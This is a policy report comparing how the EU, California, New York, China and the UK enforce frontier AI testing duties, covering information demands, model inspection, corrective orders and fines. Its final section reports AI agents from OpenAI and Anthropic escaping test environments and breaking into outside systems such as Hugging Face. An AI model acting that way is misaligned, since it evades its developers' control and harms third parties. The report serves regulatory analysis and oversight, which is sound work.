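# Enforcement powers and penalties behind frontier AI testing duties in the EU, the United States, China and the UK

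## What can stand behind a duty to test AI models

A testing duty legally requires the company that trains an AI model to evaluate it for dangerous capabilities or risks, or to publish, report or follow a plan for doing so. Such duties are recent. The European Union's AI Act has imposed one on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) follows in January 2027. China has required security assessments of certain public AI services since August 2023. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests frontier models, but no law requires developers to submit a model for testing. The consequences of neglecting a duty depend on who may demand information from the developer, who may punish it and by what means, and the four jurisdictions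 differ widely on these points.

Testing for dangerous capabilities looks for the worst that a model could help a person do, or could do by itself. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. To test for biological weapons risk, a developer might take a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, ask it the practical laboratory questions an amateur would get stuck on, and have virologists grade the answers. In a more demanding test, one group of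 novices has the model and another has only a search engine, and the developer compares how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in task.

Testing takes specialist staff, computing time and often weeks, and a bad result can mean adding safeguards and delaying release. A developer whose rivals are about to release models bears these burdens immediately, while the harm from a danger it missed would fall mostly on other people and might never come. In their preface to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, an English version of China's safety standard for generative AI, translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. Their judgement concerns one Chinese standard, but developers in other countries face similar pressure.

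### Four ways to break the duty

A legislature can punish a developer for not testing, not publishing or reporting, saying something false, or not following its own safety framework. These are separate breaches, and a law can punish any of them without the others. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models and for what it will do at each level of risk. Suppose a framework promises a three-week biological-weapons evaluation before every release. The developer could release a model with no evaluation, run the evaluation and keep the results to itself, or publish a result it knows is wrong. It could also run a two-day version, describe it accurately and release the model anyway, which would be honest but would still breach its framework.

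The European Union directly penalises failure to test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A provider that runs no evaluation infringes the Act, regardless of how much it publishes.

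California took a different approach in SB 53, which AGORA's archive of AI laws lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers a missing or non-compliant document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported safety incident, and a failure to comply with the developer's own framework.

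Skipping a test is not on that list. A developer can be punished for it only if it also leads to a listed breach, such as breaking a promise in the developer's framework or omitting the required summary of results from the transparency report due at release. A developer that promises little and keeps its promise is therefore hard to punish, although the state's attorney general might argue that a framework with no serious assessment in it is not a "compliant document". New York's penalty clause, *Section 1427* in the New York State Senate's online code, lists the same breaches in almost the same words. Both clauses name only large frontier developers, so neither sets a penalty for smaller frontier developers, which must also publish a transparency report, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements.

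Under Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine providers for conduct that includes any infringement of the relevant provisions and giving false information in reply to a Commission request. The article does not separately list a provider's departure from its own framework, but such a departure would presumably serve as evidence that the provider's evaluation fell short of Article 55.

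Chinese law also contains a direct duty to assess, but it applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a guide by a Chinese law firm, describes this security assessment as a pivotal step towards market entry. The duty is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore do not cover a model used only inside the laboratory, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to assess that kind of use.

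The American states probably settled on documents partly because violations are easier to prove. A regulator can establish that a report is missing by checking dates, but there are few settled standards for deciding whether an evaluation was good enough. Bargaining also played a part. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent third-party audits in SB 53 as the bill stood that August, but the enacted law has no such section. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the governor's amendments removed it.

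### The instruments, from mildest to most severe

Only the European Union has the full range of powers to enforce a duty to test AI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU's powers to demand information, evaluate models and request measures as an escalating sequence, backed by the power to fine. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, carries out most of the enforcement.

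The mildest enforcement power is a **demand for information**. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, including records of its evaluations, and for anything else needed to judge compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on scheduled filings instead. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. Neither statute expressly allows the agency that receives such a summary to demand the underlying test results, though New York's new AI office may add reporting requirements by regulation.

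**Inspection of the model** goes further, because the regulator does not have to rely on the developer's account. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the documents prove insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how much access evaluators can have. This may include the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try. Neither American statute contains a comparable power.

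A **corrective order** tells the developer what to change. The European Commission's *Article 93* power lets it order measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the general duties of all providers, but does not name Article 55, which contains the testing duty. The Commission can still require a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also make binding any commitments that a provider offers in talks with the AI Office, a procedure that Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition law. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. SB 53 provides for injunctions only in its chapter on whistleblowers, so an attorney general who wants one against an untested model needs authority from another law.

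A **fine** is the first of these instruments to cost the developer money by itself. A company can in principle pay it and continue the breach, so the size of the fine matters far more than it does for an order. The EU sets its maximum mainly as a percentage of worldwide revenue, while California and New York set theirs as fixed dollar amounts.

The most severe measure is **suspension or withdrawal from the market**. The Commission can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. China's Interim Measures also allow suspension. Where no other law prescribes a penalty, the authorities first seek correction and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). A product can also be removed without a formal order against its maker. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) records that in July 2023 a leading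 app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and told their developers that they lacked the licences to operate in China. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only identifies the company and its owners and doesn't cover tests.

The European Commission can use its harshest enforcement power before it opens any proceedings to fine a provider. It may order interim measures that keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent, there is a real risk of serious damage, and the evidence shows a prima facie infringement.

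### A regulator's fine and a court's penalty

An administrative fine and a civil penalty of the same size can be very different threats, because they differ in who has to go to court. A regulator imposes an administrative fine by its own decision, and the company may then challenge it in court. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a law firm's guide, classifies the Commission's fines on model providers as administrative. With a civil penalty, as in California, the state must sue and win before a court orders the company to pay.

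In the EU, the Commission investigates, then sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the file. The Commission may then fine the provider if it finds the infringement intentional or negligent. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to do so, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A judge becomes involved only after the decision, and only if the provider sues. *Recital 169*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, confirms that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or raise them, and a company with a weak case risks a larger fine by suing.

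In California, the attorney general has to start in court, which is where the European procedure ends. Only the attorney general can bring a civil suit for the penalty, and must prove the violation and ask the court for an amount that reflects its severity. The developer owes nothing until there is a judgment or a settlement. AGORA's text of SB 53 sets no standard of proof for these suits, and the phrase "preponderance of the evidence" appears only in the part on whistleblowers. The ordinary civil standard, that the violation is more likely than not, would presumably apply.

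A regulator that can impose fines still needs proof, because the Court of Justice will not uphold a fine without good evidence. But a company owes an administrative fine even if it ignores it, whereas a state must sue to collect a civil penalty. The American route is easier in one respect, because SB 53 penalizes a missing document without requiring intent or negligence, which Article 101 requires for every fine. SB 53 does not penalize a false statement, however, if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

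Fines that don't require a prior lawsuit may be quicker, but the EU's record with large technology companies suggests they can still be slow. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to bind the largest of them in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months, but Christoph notes that none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year. In that time, a developer may have released a successor to a frontier model.

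New York uses both methods. Its attorney general must sue to penalize testing and reporting breaches. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services impose a daily penalty itself, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement or files a false one. This procedure is quicker than a lawsuit, but it covers only the company's disclosure statement, not its framework or risk assessments. Both sums are civil penalties under the statute, although the daily one is in substance an administrative fine.

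The duties that these instruments support are, in brief:

| Jurisdiction | Testing duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document the tests. | 2 August 2025 |
| United States (California and New York) | Large frontier developers must publish and follow their own framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of the results. | 1 January 2026 (California); 1 January 2027 (New York) |
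| China | Providers of public generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment. | 15 August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | No legal duty: developers give government testers access to their models voluntarily. | Not applicable |

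## The EU AI Act: information demands, model evaluations, and fines of up to 3% of turnover

For the first year of the EU AI Act's testing duty, until 2 August 2026, the European Commission could not demand documents, inspect models or fine providers. It still cannot enforce the duty for some models, because providers of those already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

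Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems but left unchanged the five articles that govern the supervision of model providers, Articles 91 to 94 and Article 101. As the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a provider does not face 27 national regulators.

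The AI Act applies to any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that being based in the US does not exempt a developer. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, to whom the Commission can address its demands.

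### Requests for documents and answers

The European Commission prefers to assess providers first through informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an online answer for companies. It expects these talks to continue and perhaps intensify, and it reserves its formal powers for cases that talks do not resolve. Article 101 contains no penalty for declining to answer a question in such a talk.

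By contrast, a provider must answer a request under Article 91. The Commission can send one without suspecting a breach. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work. A provider may answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if they leave something out. It can apply for more time before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

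If a provider reports that its model gave novices no useful help with making a biological weapon, the Commission could request the test questions, the full transcripts, the grading rules and a record of which version of the model was tested. It would need these details to judge what the result shows. For example, testing a version that refuses dangerous questions provides little evidence of how much the model could help someone who gets around the refusals.

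The Digital Omnibus created a milder, "simple" request, but only for AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may ignore such a request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Model providers do not have that option under Article 91. The Commission sent them its first requests in late August 2026.

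Under Article 101, a provider that refuses a request for information or access faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to test its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the official text of the article has no such tier. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for misleading answers to the authorities under other parts of the Act.

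The Commission can also learn of a breach from companies that use a model and from the provider's own workers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a company that builds a product on another company's model complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. A provider's employees and contractors can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Members of the public have no equivalent, because the general complaints form excludes the duties of model providers.

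### Evaluating the model itself

Documents may not show whether a test was adequate, and Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own tests. Before running tests to check compliance, the office must request documents under Article 91, but it can investigate a systemic risk without doing so. The most obvious reason for such an investigation is a formal alert from the scientific panel, though the article does not require one. The office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent.

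The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what access the provider must give and by when. Under the procedural regulation of July 2026, the decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the provider must remove any technical constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. Otherwise, a provider could grant access that is too restricted for a proper evaluation. A query limit might prevent evaluators from making the thousands of attempts they need to find a rare failure, and a safety filter might hide what the underlying model can do.

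Before appointing an independent expert to carry out the evaluation, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a provider, or has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The independence rule protects the evaluation from bias, but it may also make experts harder to find, because developers hire many of the same specialists to test their models before release. Christoph already considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators thinner than the AI Office's own small team.

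According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give the EU access to its Mythos model, after months of requests. The Commission did not yet have this power at the time. A provider that refused a formal request today would risk a fine and possibly an order restricting the model.

Even now, the Commission cannot take access by force, and Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to search a model provider's offices. The Digital Omnibus does give the AI Office such a power over AI systems, including chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They could inspect a frontier developer's office in Dublin or Paris in a case about its chatbot, and the Omnibus does not expressly stop them from using what they find to enforce other parts of the Act. However, the developer's servers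 and safety researchers will often be outside the EU, in California or China.

### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 sets fewer express conditions for withdrawing a model than for ordering its provider to reduce a risk. An order to reduce a risk depends on the findings of an evaluation, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it considers the measure "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Court of Justice would expect a stronger justification for these harsher measures, since EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

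The Commission could also keep an untested model off the market until the provider produced adequate test results. It cannot order the test, because its compliance orders do not cover Article 55, but it could fine the provider for breaching that article or evaluate the model itself. Restricting the model would probably work fastest, because the provider would lose European sales until it ran the test. A restriction would work less well against a developer that had already published its model's weights, because other people would still have copies.

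Although Article 93 describes these measures as requests, a provider that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3% of turnover. *Article 94*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. Under Article 18, the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Unless the matter is too urgent, it must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it takes the measure.

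The Commission's power to order interim measures is more open to legal challenge because it comes from the procedural regulation, not the AI Act. Article 101 of the Act authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. A provider whose model the Commission had taken off the market might argue that a ban before proceedings is neither a procedural safeguard nor a detailed arrangement for them. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

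Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He says the same happened under earlier EU privacy and cybersecurity laws. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until a company can prove compliance could hurt the company more than a single fine.

### Four grounds for a fine

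Article 101 lists four separate grounds for fining a model provider, and the same maximum applies to each.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act | A provider releases a model with systemic risk without evaluating it. |
| Failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The Commission requests the transcripts of a test, and the provider sends only a summary. |
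| Failing to comply with a measure under Article 93 | The provider keeps offering a model in the EU after the Commission has told it to withdraw the model. |
| Failing to give access to a model for an evaluation | The Commission requires access to a version without safety filters, and the provider offers only the public one. |

Only the first ground requires the Commission to show that the provider broke one of its underlying duties, such as the duty to test. Under the other three, the Commission can fine a provider for obstructing supervision even if its model is safe. Righini describes each kind of obstruction as "finable on its own". Nearly all the evidence about a model is held by the company that made it. If the Commission had to prove that a model was dangerous before it could punish a refusal to share that evidence, the developers with the worst results would gain the most by refusing.

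The equal maximum matters for the same reason. A provider with annual turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for a serious breach. If the maximum fine for withholding records of that breach were only 1% of turnover, or €20 million, the provider might save €40 million by refusing to hand them over. Under the actual rule, the refusal can also cost €60 million, and the Commission may still discover the breach from a whistleblower or its own tests. The provider of a safe model would presumably pay much less for the same refusal, because the fine depends partly on how serious the infringement is.

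### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, and it can be large relative to their size. For a provider with €100 million in turnover, it is 15% of turnover. Under Article 99, the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the fixed sum or the percentage, whichever is lower, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger companies. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, has no equivalent rule.

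Other EU laws on technology companies allow higher fines, up to 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, as Christoph notes.

Article 101 does not specify which event the "preceding" financial year precedes. In EU competition law, it is normally the last full financial year before the Commission's decision. If the same rule applies here, a long investigation of a fast-growing developer would raise the maximum fine. The article also does not make clear whether a parent company's revenue counts. Under competition law, the whole corporate group's revenue generally counts, which could make the maximum many times higher for an AI laboratory inside a large technology company.

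When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take account of any commitments the provider has made, either in talks over a measure or in a code of practice. The fine must be proportionate but large enough to deter. The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, so nobody knows how close to the 3% maximum it would go for a missing biological-weapons evaluation, for example.

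Every ground for a fine requires intent or negligence, so a provider that used the best available test and missed a danger nobody then knew how to detect would have a good defence, but one that skipped the test to meet a launch date would not. The hard cases are those in which a provider ran a test that only some experts considered adequate. Frontier developers employ many of the leading specialists in testing, so they will find it difficult to argue that they did not know better.

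### From preliminary findings to the Court of Justice

The procedural regulation of July 2026 contains the rules that Article 101 requires for fining proceedings. It came into force on 10 August, eight days after the power to fine did.

The regulation is designed to keep cases short. It limits the length of the provider's response to the preliminary findings, allows the Commission to disregard late submissions, and does not provide for an oral hearing. It also restricts access to other companies' confidential evidence. The provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, but its own employees may not. This protects trade secrets but could hamper the defence in a technical case, because the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer.

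The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the decision to close the case was based on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground is especially relevant to AI because users keep finding new capabilities in a model after its release.

Under the EU treaties, a company that challenges a fine in the Court of Justice must still pay it unless the company persuades the Court to order a suspension.

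### No daily penalties for model providers

The Commission cannot charge a model provider a daily penalty for refusing to comply. The sentence that grants the power to penalise providers mentions only fines. Article 101 does refer to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, and the procedural regulation sets time limits for such payments, but these references would be a weak basis for charging a company millions of euros.

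The Digital Omnibus shows how EU legislators grant the power to impose periodic payments when they intend to. For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, its new Article 75c allows such payments to make a company submit to an investigation, answer a formal request or carry out a corrective order. The drafting is clumsy, but the ceiling appears to be 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On that reading, the payments could reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days, whatever the company's size, and would then keep growing.

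A developer could thus face daily penalties in a case about its chatbot, but not for refusing to hand over test results for the model inside it. If the developer kept refusing, the Commission could consider the length of the refusal when setting the fine. It could perhaps also send a new request and fine the developer again for ignoring it. Neither method would apply pressure as steadily as daily penalties, because the maximum fine for a refusal is the same after a year as after a week. The Commission may therefore have to rely on the threat of restricting the model instead.

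### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which offers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

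Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. Under EU product law, a manufacturer that follows an official technical standard can benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat its product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The AI Act gives this benefit to providers that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but not to those that follow a code. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding legal act.

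Until a harmonised standard exists, signatories can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Providers that have not signed must show that their own methods are good enough. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law, for example if the signatory followed the code's procedure for assessing biological risk but tested an outdated version of the model.

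The code also affects how closely the Commission watches a provider. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place greater trust in signatories, and that other providers should expect more requests for information and have to give more detail. Signing may also affect the size of a fine, since the Commission must take commitments under a code into account. This will probably help a provider that has tried to keep its commitments, but Article 101 does not rule out a larger fine for one that signed the code and then ignored it.

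### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office's safety unit, which is responsible for the most capable models, is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based partly on Politico's reporting, gives 37. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen put the number at more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, in a parliamentary reply that appears in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Office has more than 140 staff across six units.

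A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units have 71 staff combined, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an expansion of 38 people at the end of July, which may be the same recruitment. If the Commission filled all 40 posts and nobody left, the units' combined staff would be about 111.

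Critics consider this too few. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, an AI researcher estimates that more than 150 are needed. Six months before the duties on model providers began, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people to work on the AI rules. He pointed out that the UK's institute already had over 150 staff, while the AI Office had about 85.

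Recruitment has been slow. The Dagens PS article attributes this to the EU's rigid salary scales, which compete poorly with pay at AI companies. tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. The unit has still attracted some well-qualified specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names early recruits from Oxford University, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

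Headcount may matter less than these comparisons suggest, because the developers do most of the testing. The AI Office has to check their work, but only a few companies train frontier models, and the Office can bring in outside experts for evaluations. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. A team of 36 could probably examine a handful of companies closely, but it would struggle to evaluate several models at once while defending a fine in court.

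Besides limited staff, the Commission faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. SaferAI and other groups publicly urged the Commission to use its AI powers early, and Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Two months into enforcement, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of its pace and resources.

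The Digital Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff posts. The same law expands the office's work by making it the sole supervisor of many AI systems as well as the models they are built on. The office can recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on those systems, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act contain no such provision for models. The EU's own budget will therefore presumably cover the cost of evaluating a frontier model.

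## The European Commission's first information requests to model developers

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in the last full week of August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which probably had nothing to do with those incidents.

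Published accounts date the requests to 24, 26 or 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, reports the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that it had used its new powers for the first time that week, so the requests went out between Monday 24 and Wednesday 26 August. Monday is the most likely date because it comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office. The 26th is the day the news broke. Mondaq gives the 29th, a Saturday, perhaps because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

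### Security questions for some, copyright questions for others

The Commission's requests covered two subjects. According to Mondaq, one set covered model security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. This set bears on the testing duty because a developer's answer about independent evaluation, for instance, would show the Commission whether anyone else had checked the developer's results. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to test.

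The other set of requests concerned rules on training data and copyright, which a company could break even with a model that poses no danger. According to Mondaq, these requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

It is unclear how many companies received the security questions. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), gives "more than 30" as the total number of recipients, whereas Mondaq gives it as the number in the copyright group alone. Either way, the security group is probably small, because few companies train models with systemic risk. The Commission has not named any of the 30-plus companies, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they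 are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### Whether a developer must answer a "simple" request

Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The title is misleading because the Digital Omnibus lets companies ignore a "simple" request only if it concerns AI systems. To compel a reply about those systems, the Commission must adopt a formal decision, as in EU competition law.

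Article 91, which governs requests about models, provides for only one kind of request, whatever its heading. The provider "shall supply the information requested", according to the European Commission's current edition of the Act, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. According to Mondaq, when a request concerns AI systems, the Commission can punish an incomplete answer only if it asked by formal decision. Article 91 mentions fines for incomplete answers to any request, so its requests resemble those made by formal decision, which are compulsory.

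Article 91 requires the Commission to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not of fines for failing to reply. A small company that ignored the letter could argue that it had not been negligent, because the letter used the word "simple" and contained no warning about failing to reply. The argument would be much weaker from a frontier developer with a legal department.

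A false answer carries the same maximum fine as a failure to test, normally 3% of turnover. If a developer with turnover of €10 billion told the Commission that outside experts had spent three weeks testing whether its model could help with cyberattacks, when they had spent only two days, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The higher maximum of 7% of turnover, mentioned in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, applies to AI practices the Act bans outright.

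### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission confirmed the requests a month later but would not say whether either company had received one, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

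Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports that the AI Office asked about an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about an Anthropic model that had gained access to three organisations. It adds that the office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

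These were probably the August requests, not a new round. Speaking in Dublin, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. Her quoted remarks do not mention the inadequate documents. That claim comes from Euronews, whose report includes no response from either company. If the claim is correct, the formal request mattered, because a developer risks no fine under Article 101 for leaving something out of an informal briefing.

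In May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. The report was required only if the Act applied to those models while OpenAI was testing them, and lawyers disagree about whether it did.

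### Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested

The Commission can fine a developer for one of these break-ins only if the developer infringed the Act, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

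Four members of the European Parliament read the Act the same way, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on it. They argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports. They want the gap closed, so they have no obvious reason to understate the Act's reach.

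The Commission rejects this, though its officials have explained its position in different ways. It told Soares that a provider's obligations run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP in October that the Act can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official told Euronews, more cautiously, that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

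The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but the Commission can impose a fine only for breach of a particular provision. Its best option is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. If no duty applied before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The Commission could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are providers with continuing duties because they already offer other models in the EU. It could also argue that Article 2 protects their experiments but not the damage those experiments do to others.

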